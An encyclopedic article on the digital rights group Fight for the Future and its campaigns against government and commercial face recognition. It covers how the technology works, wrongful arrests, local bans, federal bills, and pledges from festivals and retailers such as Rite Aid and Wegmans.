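# Fight for the Future and its campaigns against facial recognition and AI surveillance

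## The group, its methods and how face recognition works

Fight for the Future is a small American digital rights group that runs online pressure campaigns about privacy, surveillance and free expression. Tiffiniy Cheng and Holmes Wilson founded it in Massachusetts in October 2011. Its early campaigns dealt with copyright law and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2019 it began calling for a US federal ban on face recognition. This software turns an image of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists to find or confirm an identity. The group later made the same demand of stores, venues and device makers, and it now campaigns on other AI systems too.

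### Founders and staff

Cheng and Wilson met in high school in Worcester. Before Fight for the Future, they ran Downhill Battle, a campaign that opposed the major record labels and promoted file sharing as civil disobedience, according to Dunham's (2016) case study *Fight for the Future and Net Neutrality* in the International Journal of Communication. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Fight For The Future Inc* list both founders as co-directors in the year to June 2017 and as former co-directors a year later. Both left the payroll, but Fight for the Future's *Staff* page still lists Wilson on both of the organization's boards and Cheng as president of one.

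Sarah Roth-Gaudette joined as chief operating officer in 2015 and has been executive director since 2018. Evan Greer, a trans activist and touring musician, speaks for the group in public, shapes its strategy and messaging, and deals with legislators and the press. Greer was campaign director in 2016, is listed in the filings as deputy director from the year to June 2019, and has been director since the year to June 2022, a title she still had in a September 2026 statement. Caitlin Seeley George, the campaigns and managing director, leads the work on face recognition.

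Fight for the Future's staff page lists 17 people. Two of them write software, one is a designer and one is a policy lawyer, an unusual mix for an advocacy group of this size. The group has no central office. Its mission statement, *The Future is Ours*, describes the team as "intentionally small".

### How a campaign runs

A typical campaign begins with a web page that makes one demand and gives visitors a tool for contacting whoever can grant it, usually by email or phone. One early version sent faxes, partly as a joke about the last people still using them. The group then releases a coalition letter, a public demand signed by many organizations. Musicians and actors also lend their names. Fight for the Future lists the guitarist Tom Morello, the actress Evangeline Lilly and the film director Lilly Wachowski among its supporters. All of this gives reporters something to write about, and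 the group openly uses press coverage to pressure its targets. In August 2025, for instance, the Associated Press covered a demand that some 60 US universities end campus surveillance, made by 30 rights organizations that Fight for the Future had brought together.

The method dates from the fight over the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill in the House of Representatives that would have given law enforcement more power to block websites accused of copyright infringement. Fight for the Future, then four months old with a staff of five, built a tool that let any website black out its front page for a day and show visitors a form for contacting their representatives. On January 18, 2012, about 115,000 sites took part, by the Boston Globe's count, and Congress shelved the bill. Ashoka's *Tiffiniy Cheng* (2016), a profile by the fellowship organization that had just selected her, puts the number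 of people who called or emailed at 24 million.

Copyhype, a blog hostile to the protest, traced the blackout to a planning call on which the campaigners proposed that sites block their pages and send visitors to email Congress. Someone at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, then suggested blacking out logos as an easier alternative. By Copyhype's account, this was more than a month before Jimmy Wales raised the idea on Wikipedia. The story suggests that a handful of people provided the plan and the code for a protest that reached its audience through Google, Wikipedia and Reddit. It is weaker evidence for Copyhype's own conclusion that insiders staged a popular revolt.

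Dunham found a similar division of labor in the net neutrality campaign of 2014 and 2015. Fight for the Future built a website for each of the 535 members of Congress showing where that member stood. With two other groups, Demand Progress and Free Press, it organized Internet Slowdown Day, when sites displayed banners warning of a slower internet. It also wrote a form with a prefilled message for sending comments to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the regulator deciding the matter. The group had no lawyer or Washington office at the time, so it relied on larger partners for legal work and lobbying. Dunham credits it with a vital role in the coalition and notes that the White House invited Cheng to help shape its position.

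Dunham's account relies heavily on interviews with Wilson and on the group's own numbers, which are inconsistent. He reports that more than 40,000 sites took part in Slowdown Day, while Ashoka reports more than 100,000. The claim that the group funneled one million of the four million comments also comes from the group itself. The FCC adopted the rules in 2015 but revoked them in 2017. Fight for the Future's *Sharing our Playbook* recounts that the group then turned to the states.

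Campaigns on the scale of 2012 are no longer the norm. For 2025, Fight for the Future counts 28 new campaign pages, 19,767 calls and 83,800 "actions", a word it does not define. That averages about 3,000 actions and 700 calls per page. Even if every call had gone to Congress, each office would have received only about 37 that year. Legislators are unlikely to worry about numbers like these on their own, so the method depends more on the 515 organizations and artists who signed the group's coalition letters that year, and on the reporters who covered them.

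### Money and the charge of being an industry front

Fight for the Future is two legal entities that share one staff. Fight for the Future, Inc. is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby without a fixed limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. The Fight for the Future Education Fund is a 501(c)(3) charity. Its donors get the deduction, and in return the law limits its lobbying. Both entities pay Greer and Roth-Gaudette.

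The 501(c)(4) had 12 employees in the year to June 2025, according to the filing republished in Civic Intelligence's *Fight for the Future Inc*. It and the Fight for the Future Education Fund together spent about $2.6 million that year. The table shows their income, based on that filing, the Education Fund's audited accounts, and earlier filings from two ProPublica pages, one on the 501(c)(4) and the other titled *Fight For The Future Education Fund*.

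| Year to June | 501(c)(4) income | 501(c)(3) income | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,541,884 | $812,543 | $3,354,427 |
| 2023 | $1,692,701 | $1,292,248 | $2,984,949 |
| 2024 | $832,603 | $1,926,900 | $2,759,503 |
| 2025 | $1,096,511 | $2,345,978 | $3,442,489 |

In its appeal for 2026 the group writes that it has lost "a number of major funding sources" over several years because of its positions, but it names none of them. The accounts partly support this. Combined income fell by about 18% between 2022 and 2024, but by June 2025 new money had more than made up the difference. The accounts would not yet show the loss of a funder after that date. The bigger change is that the charity, which took in a third as much as the lobbying arm in 2022, took in twice as much by 2025, so more of the group's income now comes with limits on lobbying. Two donors provided about 79% of the Education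 Fund's contributions in the latest year, although the group says in its appeal that small donations from thousands of people make the work possible.

Critics have long argued that the group's real backers are technology companies. The Trichordist's *Anti-Copyright “Fight For The Future” and their 1% Grassroots* (2016), a post on the musician David Lowery's blog, calls the group a "cynical astroturf lobbying organization", meaning that it disguises corporate campaigns as popular ones. Lowery points to a chart of its 2015 finances and to 86,000 identical comments that its tool sent to the US Copyright Office. The comments are weak evidence because a pre-filled form produces identical text whether or not the people submitting it are real. They mostly show that each comment took little effort.

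Fight for the Future has received corporate donations. Dunham lists Yelp and Reddit as funders, and InfluenceWatch, a critical profile, adds the search engine DuckDuckGo and the internet company Data Foundry. Both also list large foundations, including Ford and Knight. Foundations are the main donors in the grant records that Grantable's *Fight for the Future Education Fund* draws from tax filings. The Ford Foundation gave about $1.6 million of the $4.2 million in grants to the charity between 2020 and 2024.

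Greer answered a related accusation, that a crowdfunded billboard attacking a member of Congress was "dark money", by saying that small sums from ordinary people are about as far from dark money as one can get. That reply covers one billboard and does not settle who pays for the rest. The group's choice of targets is a better defense. Fight for the Future (2022) accused Amazon and Google of "funding lies and astroturf operations" for paying for a supposed small-business lobby. That year it also campaigned, alongside Yelp and DuckDuckGo, for antitrust bills that Amazon and Google opposed. A front for Silicon Valley as a whole would be unlikely to do this. But a group whose corporate donors are smaller firms with their own disputes with Google might, and the evidence does not rule out this milder version of the critics' point.

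The group's ties to cryptocurrency may be more relevant today. The second-largest funder in Grantable's records is the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for blockchain-based finance, which gave $575,000 in 2023 and 2024. Fight for the Future's 501(c)(4) held about $545,000 in cryptocurrency in June 2025, and the group lists defending blockchain among its aims for 2026. None of this bears directly on face recognition, and no donor named here has an obvious commercial stake in a ban on it.

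### How face recognition works

A face recognition system starts with an image from a phone, passport or ceiling camera. Software finds, crops and straightens the face. A neural network then converts the picture into a template, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The numbers do not correspond to simple measurements such as the distance between the eyes.

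To compare two faces, the system computes a similarity score from their templates. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the templates, treated as vectors *a* and *b*: (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|). It approaches 1 as the vectors get closer to pointing in the same direction. The operator sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match, although a score never proves identity. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system treats two different people as the same person, but it also makes the system miss more of the people it is looking for.

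The system uses the score differently depending on the task. One-to-one matching checks whether someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many matching compares a face with a database of faces to find out who it is. A store looking for banned customers does this by comparing the faces its cameras capture with a watchlist, a stored set of those customers' faces.

The more faces a system searches, the more likely it is to produce a false match. If a comparison between two strangers yields a false match with probability *f*, and the comparisons are independent, a search against *N* stored faces yields at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* is one in a million, a search against a watchlist of 1,000 faces will trigger a false alert for about 0.1% of passers-by who are not on it. With a database of a million faces and the same threshold, the figure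 rises to about 63%.

The best-known public tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs developers' algorithms on large sets of government photographs. In 2018 NIST reported that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in only about 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, down from 4% in 2014. The following year it tested 189 algorithms for differences between demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. In one-to-many searches, African American women had the highest rates of false matches. The gaps varied enormously between algorithms and were very small for some of the most accurate. NIST has kept testing and developers have kept improving their software, so these figures describe older versions. They also come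 largely from photos of people facing a camera in decent light, unlike images of shoppers walking past one.

Even a very accurate system can produce mostly wrong alerts when few of the people it scans are on the watchlist. In an invented example, a store scans 10,000 shoppers a day, 5 of whom are on its watchlist. The system catches 90% of those 5 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On an average day that gives 4.5 correct alerts and about 10 wrong ones, so roughly two in three alerts are wrong. If the system wrongly flags only 0.01% and still catches 90%, there is about one wrong alert a day, and more than four in five alerts are correct.

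The improvement may not reach everyone equally. If the 0.01% rate held for nine in ten shoppers in the invented store, but the other tenth belonged to a group whose rate was ten times higher, the store would get about 1.9 wrong alerts a day. Slightly more than half of them would involve that group.

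## Asking governments to ban their own use of face recognition

Fight for the Future opened BanFacialRecognition.com on July 9, 2019. The group used the site to call on Congress to ban all government use of face recognition, and visitors could use its contact form to write to local, state and federal lawmakers. In its launch statement, Fight for the Future (2019) called itself the first national organization to demand a complete federal ban. The weekend before the launch, news broke that the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, were searching millions of driver's license photos without the drivers' consent.

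In September more than 30 organizations began sharing the site, which had a map of where agencies used the technology and where local campaigns were trying to stop it. Fight for the Future's *30+ organizations plan grassroots push to ban law enforcement use* (2019) claimed that the groups had a combined 15 million members and came from across the political spectrum. Most of those listed, such as MoveOn, Greenpeace USA and Color of Change, are on the left.

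### The argument for a ban

The campaign's first argument is about scale. Following one person through a city used to take a team of officers. Software connected to existing cameras can record where everyone goes at little extra cost, so the campaign warned on its launch page of automated monitoring of an entire population. People can avoid being tracked by phone if they leave it at home, but they have almost no way to avoid face recognition.

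The group's argument against regulation is more disputed. The site accused Silicon Valley lobbyists of asking for light rules so that companies could keep selling the technology. Greer told the Seattle Times that calls for regulation from Google, Microsoft and Amazon were an "industry trap", as Hellmann (2019) reported in *Advocacy group launches national campaign to ban facial-recognition technology from government use*. The group seems to reason that rules give police departments legal cover to buy a system and give vendors a dependable market, while enforcement falls largely to the agencies that want to use it. If that is right, and if the monitoring is as dangerous as the group believes, only a ban would be adequate.

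The claim that regulation spreads face recognition looks more plausible for light rules than for strict ones. Washington state gives it some support. In 2020 the state passed a law, backed by Microsoft and sponsored by a state senator who worked for the company, that lets agencies use face recognition under conditions. In Detroit, by contrast, searches have fallen by 91% since 2023 under stricter rules, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

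The campaign heavily publicizes errors and racial bias, but its argument also applies to accurate systems, which would monitor a population better than faulty ones. Tawana Petty of the Detroit Community Technology Project, one of the partner groups, objected to the technology "even if the algorithms are fixed". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an older and larger digital rights group, also holds that police should not have face recognition however accurate it is, a position Guariglia (2025) restates in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*.

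This is fortunate for the campaign, because its most striking error figure is out of date. In 2019 the campaign claimed on its site that face recognition picks the wrong person up to 98% of the time. Biometric Update's *U.S. advocacy group launches campaign for national ban on government facial recognition* traces the number to London's Metropolitan Police, who had confirmed only 2 of 104 alerts as correct. For the year to September 2025, the same force reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned, and 962 arrests. Critics can no longer argue that the alerts are nearly always wrong, though they can still object to scanning three million faces to make 962 arrests.

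Greer also compared face recognition to nuclear and biological weapons and asked people to imagine going back in time to stop governments from building them. The comparison implies that some technologies are dangerous enough to justify giving up their benefits, and that a ban is easier before governments depend on them. It fits biological weapons better than nuclear ones, because a 1972 treaty bans biological weapons outright. The main nuclear treaty lets five states keep their arsenals and restricts everyone else, which is closer to the regulation that Greer rejects.

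The practical differences are larger. A nuclear bomb needs scarce material that inspectors can track. Face recognition runs on ordinary computers and already unlocks millions of phones, so no law could prevent it from existing. A ban on government use is easier to enforce, because agencies leave contracts, budgets and court records. But by 2019 it was partly too late to prevent government use, as the group's own complaint about the FBI and ICE shows. The comparison conveys how serious Greer thinks the danger is, but it is a poor guide to how a ban would work.

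### The case for regulation

Police argue that a ban would leave serious crimes unsolved. In 2018 a gunman who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland refused to give his name, and police identified him by searching his photo against a state database. The New York Police Department reported 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests in 2019, including matches in 68 murder cases. These matches are leads, and the department did not say how many ended in a conviction or how many cases detectives would have solved without them.

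Evidence about crime rates is thin. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, repeats the critics' point that no clear body of evidence shows a meaningful reduction in crime. At least one study has found a reduction. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, in the journal *Cities* in 2024, compared 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020 and linked police adoption of face recognition to lower rates of homicide and other violent felonies, and not to wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. However, cities choose when to adopt the technology and may change other things about their policing at the same time. A 2022 study that Johnson co-wrote linked police use to larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates, but it looked at a single period rather than change over time.

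Many policy researchers therefore want strict limits. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology proposed in 2016 that police should need individual suspicion for any search and a court order to search driver's license photos. Representative Ted Lieu's Facial Recognition Act takes a similar approach. Its 2022 version would have required a warrant, limited most searches to serious violent felonies, and barred police from arresting anyone based on a match alone. Lieu's bill has not passed either. LegiPlex's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) dates the bill's latest introduction to July 23, 2025.

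Supporters of regulation have a good reply to the argument from scale. Comparing one crime-scene image with a set of mugshots is not monitoring a population, and a law could allow that while forbidding live tracking through street cameras. Supporters of a ban doubt that police would keep to that limit, since both uses need the same software and databases. The wrongful arrests and what happened to the city bans both offer evidence on how police behave under rules.

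### Wrongful arrests

In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the victims, counted 15 people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a false face recognition match. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists the ten states where these arrests happened. A case has since become public in Kentucky, which was not on the list, so the total is now at least 16 people. Most of the victims are Black.

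The true number is probably higher, because people can only report a false match if they learn that police used one. The known number is also small compared with the number of searches. New York alone had nearly 10,000 requests in 2019. New York police used to say they knew of no false arrest in the city based on a match, but in April 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams after a match, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

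Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, was jailed for six months over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Yu and Wessler describe in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* how her name reached the police. A bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through face recognition and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photos by eye, thought the two women looked alike and did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland.

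A photo lineup can appear to confirm such an error. Face recognition finds the people in a database who most resemble the suspect, so a false match is usually a lookalike. If police then put the lookalike's photo among photos of random people, a witness is likely to choose it. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the arrests to lineups of this kind. One of those arrested was Robert Dillon, whom Florida police accused of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU, the police did not tell the judge that an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, or that a search of license plate readers had not found Dillon's car nearby.

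The industry's trade press blames the police for these cases. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, faults them for treating possible matches as grounds for arrest when they are only leads. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* adds that the top-ranked algorithms now show very little bias and that Dillon is white. Both points are fair, but better software would not fix the lineup problem, because a closer lookalike is, if anything, more likely to fool a witness.

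Supporters of a ban answer that police already have rules against this and ignore them. Guariglia cites a Washington Post investigation that found officers routinely arresting the most likely match without investigating first. In the Kentucky case, according to the complaint, Florence police had a policy of treating matches only as leads, yet a detective relied on one to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank.

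Courts and legislatures have begun to add rules that are harder to ignore. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that on November 6, 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020, bars officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a photo lineup. Indiana has a similar law. If such rules hold, they should prevent most arrests like those on the ACLU's list. They would not limit mass monitoring, the campaign's main reason for wanting a ban.

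### City and state bans

San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts, had banned their own agencies from using face recognition before BanFacialRecognition.com opened, so the campaign could not have caused either ban. Oakland passed its ban a week after the launch, in a vote that was already scheduled. Boston, New Orleans, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, passed bans in 2020 and 2021. Yu and Wessler now count more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions that forbid police to use the technology.

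Fight for the Future gave local activists tools and publicity, but groups such as Oakland Privacy and the ACLU's state branches did much of the work in city halls. Many of the votes came during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Mills, too, attributes the bans largely to community pressure. It is hard to name a city that would have voted differently without the national campaign.

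Some of the bans did not last. Virginia passed a law in 2021 that stopped local police from using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorized it. A year later the legislature authorized it for a long list of purposes. The 2022 law requires software that scores at least 98% in federal accuracy tests, and it bars police from including matches in warrant applications. The warrant rule is meant to make police find other evidence, but it also means the judge may never learn how police first identified the suspect.

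New Orleans loosened its ban in July 2022, 19 months after passing it, though Mills still lists the city among those with a ban. The council acted at the request of a mayor and police chief facing a rise in murders. The new rules let police request searches in violent crime cases, with human examiners checking the results. Records obtained by Politico showed about 15 completed searches in roughly the first ten months, and one arrest. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that officers had meanwhile been receiving live alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned passers-by for wanted people. The alerts had played a part in at least 34 arrests, and the police chief had paused them a month earlier. Within a year of the rule change, police were taking part in live tracking that the rules were supposed to exclude. This is the best evidence for the claim that limited permission leads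 to mass scanning.

Police can also get around outright bans by asking other agencies to run searches for them. In 2024 the Washington Post found that San Francisco police had done this at least five times since the city's ban, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, where the council had restricted the technology in 2020, got at least 13 searches from a neighboring department. These are small numbers for cities of that size, so the bans probably reduced use a great deal. But a city can bind only its own employees, and the databases belong to states, federal agencies and companies, which is a strong reason for wanting a federal law.

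### The bills in Congress

Senator Ed Markey, Representative Pramila Jayapal and other Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on June 25, 2020, a day after Robert Williams told his story in the Washington Post. It would have stopped federal agencies from using face recognition. Because Congress cannot simply order local police to stop using it, the bill would have required states and cities to adopt similar policies to receive money from the Byrne program, the main federal grant for local policing.

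Although the bill is called a moratorium, it would have lasted until Congress passed another law. Greer gave it the group's "full endorsement" and asked Congress to cover companies and schools next, in a statement that Common Dreams republished as *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020).

The bill did not advance that session. Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium* reported that its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021. They did so again in March 2023 and most recently on September 25, 2026. The current version covers identification by face, voice or gait. It would bar courts from admitting information that agencies collected in violation of it and would let people sue, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). IANS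 names the ACLU, EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) among the bill's backers, but not Fight for the Future.

In 2019 the group pointed to Jim Jordan, a Republican, as a sign that both parties were worried about face recognition. But the sponsors named in the later announcements are all Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent.

A narrower bill followed after immigration agents began using a phone app to scan people's faces in the street. EPIC (2026) objected that ICE lets nobody opt out and keeps the data for 15 years. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported on a government plan to give the technology to local police. Senator Markey's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in February 2026, would ban ICE, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and local officers deputized for immigration work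 from acquiring or using face recognition in the United States, and would require them to delete the data they hold within 30 days. It would also ban them from using information from anyone else's system, which would close the loophole that police in San Francisco and Austin used.

The two bills differ mainly in whom they cover:

| | Moratorium Act (2026 version) | ICE Out of Our Faces Act |
|---|---|---|
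| Federal agencies covered | All | ICE and CBP |
| State and local police | Pressure through federal grants | Only officers deputized for immigration work |
| Right to sue | Yes | Yes |
| Last known step | Reintroduced September 25, 2026 | In committee since February 2026 |

Although the immigration bill covers few agencies, it bans a broad range of uses. Read literally, it would also end CBP's face checks on travelers at airports, which are far more routine than street scans and which many people may not mind. That could make the bill harder to pass.

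In Fight for the Future's *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026), Lia Holland, the group's campaigns and communications director, called a ban for ICE "a great start" and repeated the demand for bans on face recognition use by cities, states and businesses. In the House, the bill went to the Homeland Security Committee and the Judiciary Committee, which Jordan chairs. Congress Docket's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026) shows no action after February 5. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027.

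### The IRS and ID.me

A narrower demand got a result much faster. In November 2021 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, announced that people would soon need an account with a private company, ID.me, to see their tax records online. To open one, they had to photograph an identity document and take a video selfie, and software compared the face in the selfie with the one on the document (one-to-one matching). People could still file a tax return without an account.

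The plan got little attention until January 2022, when the security journalist Brian Krebs described trying to sign up. ID.me's chief executive then said the company did not use one-to-many matching, but admitted two days later that it searched new selfies against a database to catch fraud. Fight for the Future, EPIC, the Algorithmic Justice League and others launched a petition site called Dump ID.me. Republican senators wrote to the IRS on February 3, and Democrats in both chambers wrote on February 7. That day the IRS said it would stop using an outside company's face recognition for new accounts.

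The group's effect on this outcome is impossible to isolate. Its petition gave reporters an organized opposition to quote, but Bloomberg had reported in late January that the Treasury was already looking at alternatives, and the company's false statement did damage independently of any campaign. The demand was also easy to grant because one agency could change its policy without a vote, both parties were complaining, and tax season was starting.

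The IRS retreated less than its announcement suggested. Two weeks later it kept ID.me but let people prove their identity in a live video interview with a company employee instead of taking a selfie. It also promised that ID.me would delete the selfies. In 2025 new users still signed up through ID.me and had the same two options.

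## Pressing stores, venues and device makers not to scan faces

In September 2019, two months after opening its campaign against government use of face recognition, Fight for the Future began asking companies to give up the technology too. A company can agree much faster than Congress because one executive can decide without a vote, but that decision can be reversed just as quickly, and the public may never find out.

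### How the group gets a promise

The group's method has changed little since then. It asks companies whether they scan faces and publishes a list of them sorted by their answers. It also recruits people the companies depend on, who join the public in pressing for a written promise. Someone then has to check that the companies keep that promise.

It is hard to find out which companies scan faces, because a face recognition camera can look like any other camera and few laws require a notice. The ACLU asked 20 large retailers in 2018, and all but two refused to answer. More recently, the news site Gothamist asked nearly 50 retailers about their New York City stores, and most declined to answer. A list built on voluntary answers is therefore least reliable for the companies that matter most, those that scan faces and don't want to disclose it.

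Publishing the list puts pressure on companies that stay silent, but it also gives free publicity to firms that never meant to scan anyone. Recruiting supporters works best when the target cannot replace them, as with a festival and its musicians. It works less well against a supermarket, which has no equivalent group and can lose a few annoyed shoppers without much harm.

How much a promise not to scan faces protects people depends on its wording. A company that says it has "no plans" to do so can still make a plan next month, and a festival organizer's promise may not cover the police or a performer's own security team. A clear public promise has some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies that deceive their customers. But somebody has to notice the breach first. Checking is slow and gets little press coverage, and campaigners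 seem to skip this step most often.

### Music festivals

The festival campaign responded to signs of interest in facial recognition from the concert industry. In 2018 Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, invested in Blink Identity, a start-up that wanted fans to enter by walking past a camera instead of showing a ticket. Later that year Rolling Stone reported that a kiosk at a Taylor Swift concert had scanned fans' faces to look for her stalkers.

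Fight for the Future published a list of festivals and recruited Tom Morello, the singer Amanda Palmer and other musicians. In October 2019, Greer and Morello declared victory in BuzzFeed News. More than 40 large festivals, including Coachella, Bonnaroo and South by Southwest, had said publicly that they had no plans to use face recognition. Ticketmaster made a similar statement about its clients' venues.

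There is no public evidence that any of the 40 festivals had planned to scan faces, so the campaign may not have changed any of their plans. There is also no public evidence that any of them scans faces today, which could mean that the promises worked or that the organizers never much wanted the technology. The group does not seem to have gone back to all 40 to ask. Ticketmaster is more likely to have changed its plans, since its parent company had invested in the technology, although Blink's product may not have been ready.

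A promise not to scan faces also doesn't cover scans of other body parts. In 2021 the ticketing company AXS, which belongs to the same group as Coachella's promoter, introduced Amazon's palm scanners at Red Rocks, a large amphitheater in Colorado. Fight for the Future and several hundred artists protested, and by 2023 the venue had stopped using the scanners. This victory was smaller than the one over the festivals, but it involved scanners that were already in use.

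### Universities, venues and stadiums

The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) drafted a policy that would have allowed face recognition on its security cameras. Fight for the Future ran photos of about 400 athletes and faculty members through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 58 of them to mugshots. Students also objected, and UCLA dropped the plan in February 2020. In a 2025 letter to universities, the group widened its demand from face recognition to all campus surveillance. That broader demand is much harder for an administrator to grant or for anyone to verify.

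In 2023 more than 100 artists pledged not to play at venues that scan faces. Some small venues also promised not to use the technology, which was probably an easy promise to make. The 2025 campaign against the National Football League had a harder target. The league already used one-to-one matching to check the faces of staff, vendors and journalists entering restricted areas. These people are less free to refuse than fans are.

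### Stores

The store campaign began in June 2021. Fight for the Future announced in *As Albertsons, Lowes, and Macy's continue to use facial recognition in stores* that more than 35 organizations had joined by mid-July. The group's scorecard listed Albertsons, Lowe's and Macy's as users of the technology. Walgreens, McDonald's, 7-Eleven and Best Buy had not made their policies clear. Home Depot, Target, Costco, CVS, Dollar Tree and Verizon said they did not use it and had no plans to.

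Fight for the Future said thousands of tweets and emails had led to commitments from Walmart and Kroger. It presented only these two, of the eight retailers with good answers, as having responded to pressure. Even Walmart's promise may have changed nothing in its stores, because the company had tested face recognition against shoplifters and abandoned it by 2015.

Most of the chains that were scanning faces in 2021 continued to do so. The ACLU describes Lowe's use as confirmed and reports that Macy's appears to be using the technology in New York City, where the law requires businesses to post a notice if they collect such data. Home Depot's answer came into question in 2025, when a shopper in Illinois sued the chain after seeing a green box around his face on a self-checkout screen. The box suggests that software had detected a face, but it does not show that the software identified him.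 Outsiders cannot easily tell detection from identification, which is part of why promises like Home Depot's are hard to check.

### Rite Aid and Wegmans

The most detailed evidence of errors in stores comes from the FTC's case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the agency barred Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. Lane (2026) recalls in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that the chain's system had repeatedly misidentified Black women as shoplifters. Its watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people, and the company told employees not to reveal the system to customers or the press.

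According to the FTC's complaint, one watchlist photo set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. One person could not plausibly have visited all those stores in that time, so many of the alerts must have been false. Calculations of false matches usually treat every stored face as equally likely to cause one, but a blurry photo can cause hundreds. Software has improved since 2020, but a store that fills its watchlist with poor pictures will lose some of the benefit.

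Staff can also misread a correct similarity score. A skating rink in Michigan threw out a Black teenager after a false match and defended itself by saying the software had shown a "97 percent match". A similarity score of 97% does not mean there is a 97% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

Rite Aid stopped scanning faces in 2020, the year before the store campaign, while Reuters was investigating the chain. Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, so the ban now has little practical effect.

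Wegmans, an East Coast supermarket chain, became the main example in January 2026, when Gothamist reported on notices in its New York City stores disclosing that they scan faces. A disclosure law required the notices, and years of questions to retailers had not revealed the scanning. Wegmans says the system is a safety measure that it uses in a small fraction of its stores. It promises not to share face data with anyone and to treat a match as one lead among several.

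The defense has gaps. Wegmans says it uses the data only to identify people already flagged for misconduct, but it also says police can supply names in missing persons cases, and a missing person may have done nothing wrong. It will not say how long it keeps the data. The ACLU adds that the company has not named its vendor or said what share of its alerts are false. It also notes that Wegmans can call the police about a match without sharing any face data, so its promise about sharing data protects shoppers less than it seems to. Wegmans may well have avoided Rite Aid's mistakes, but people outside the company don't have enough information to tell.

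### Laws on business use

Portland, Oregon, has barred businesses open to the public from using face recognition since 2021. The Wegmans news prompted a similar law in Erie County, which includes Buffalo. County legislator Lawrence Dupre at first proposed only to make stores post a notice and to bar them from selling the data, according to The Buffalo Criterion's *Legislator Lawrence J. Dupre Introduces “Biometrics Transparency and Privacy Act” Local Law*. By April the proposal had become a ban. Audacy's *Erie County's biometrics ban may end up in court* reports that it passed seven to three, with only Democrats in favor. Republican Lindsay Lorigo had wanted to require a notice instead.

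Dupre argued that a sign on the door had never been enough protection. That is true for shoppers with no other supermarket nearby. But signs in New York City first exposed Wegmans, so notice rules are more useful to campaigners than his remark implies.

The county executive signed the law on May 26, and it took effect on June 5, according to Barclay Damon's *Have You Complied With Erie County's New Biometric Privacy Law?* (2026). Businesses that held customers' biometric data had until July 5 to tell the county. They must also certify that they have deleted it, so the county relies heavily on self-reporting. *Erie County, New York, bans businesses from using facial recognition* (Maung, 2026) reports that some residents worry immigration agents could get stores' face data. Deleting the data reduces that risk, but government agencies are exempt from the law and can still scan faces themselves.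 There is no sign that Fight for the Future had a direct part in the law.

In New York City, the group belongs to Ban the Scan, a coalition of 27 organizations that supports Intro 0213, a City Council bill against face recognition in businesses open to the public. Greer helped organize a rally for the bill in August 2026 outside Madison Square Garden, whose owner, James Dolan, has used the technology to keep out lawyers from firms that are suing his company. At another of his venues, Radio City Music Hall, staff turned away a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop because of where she worked. Hacked company files later turned out to include a three-page dossier on Greer.

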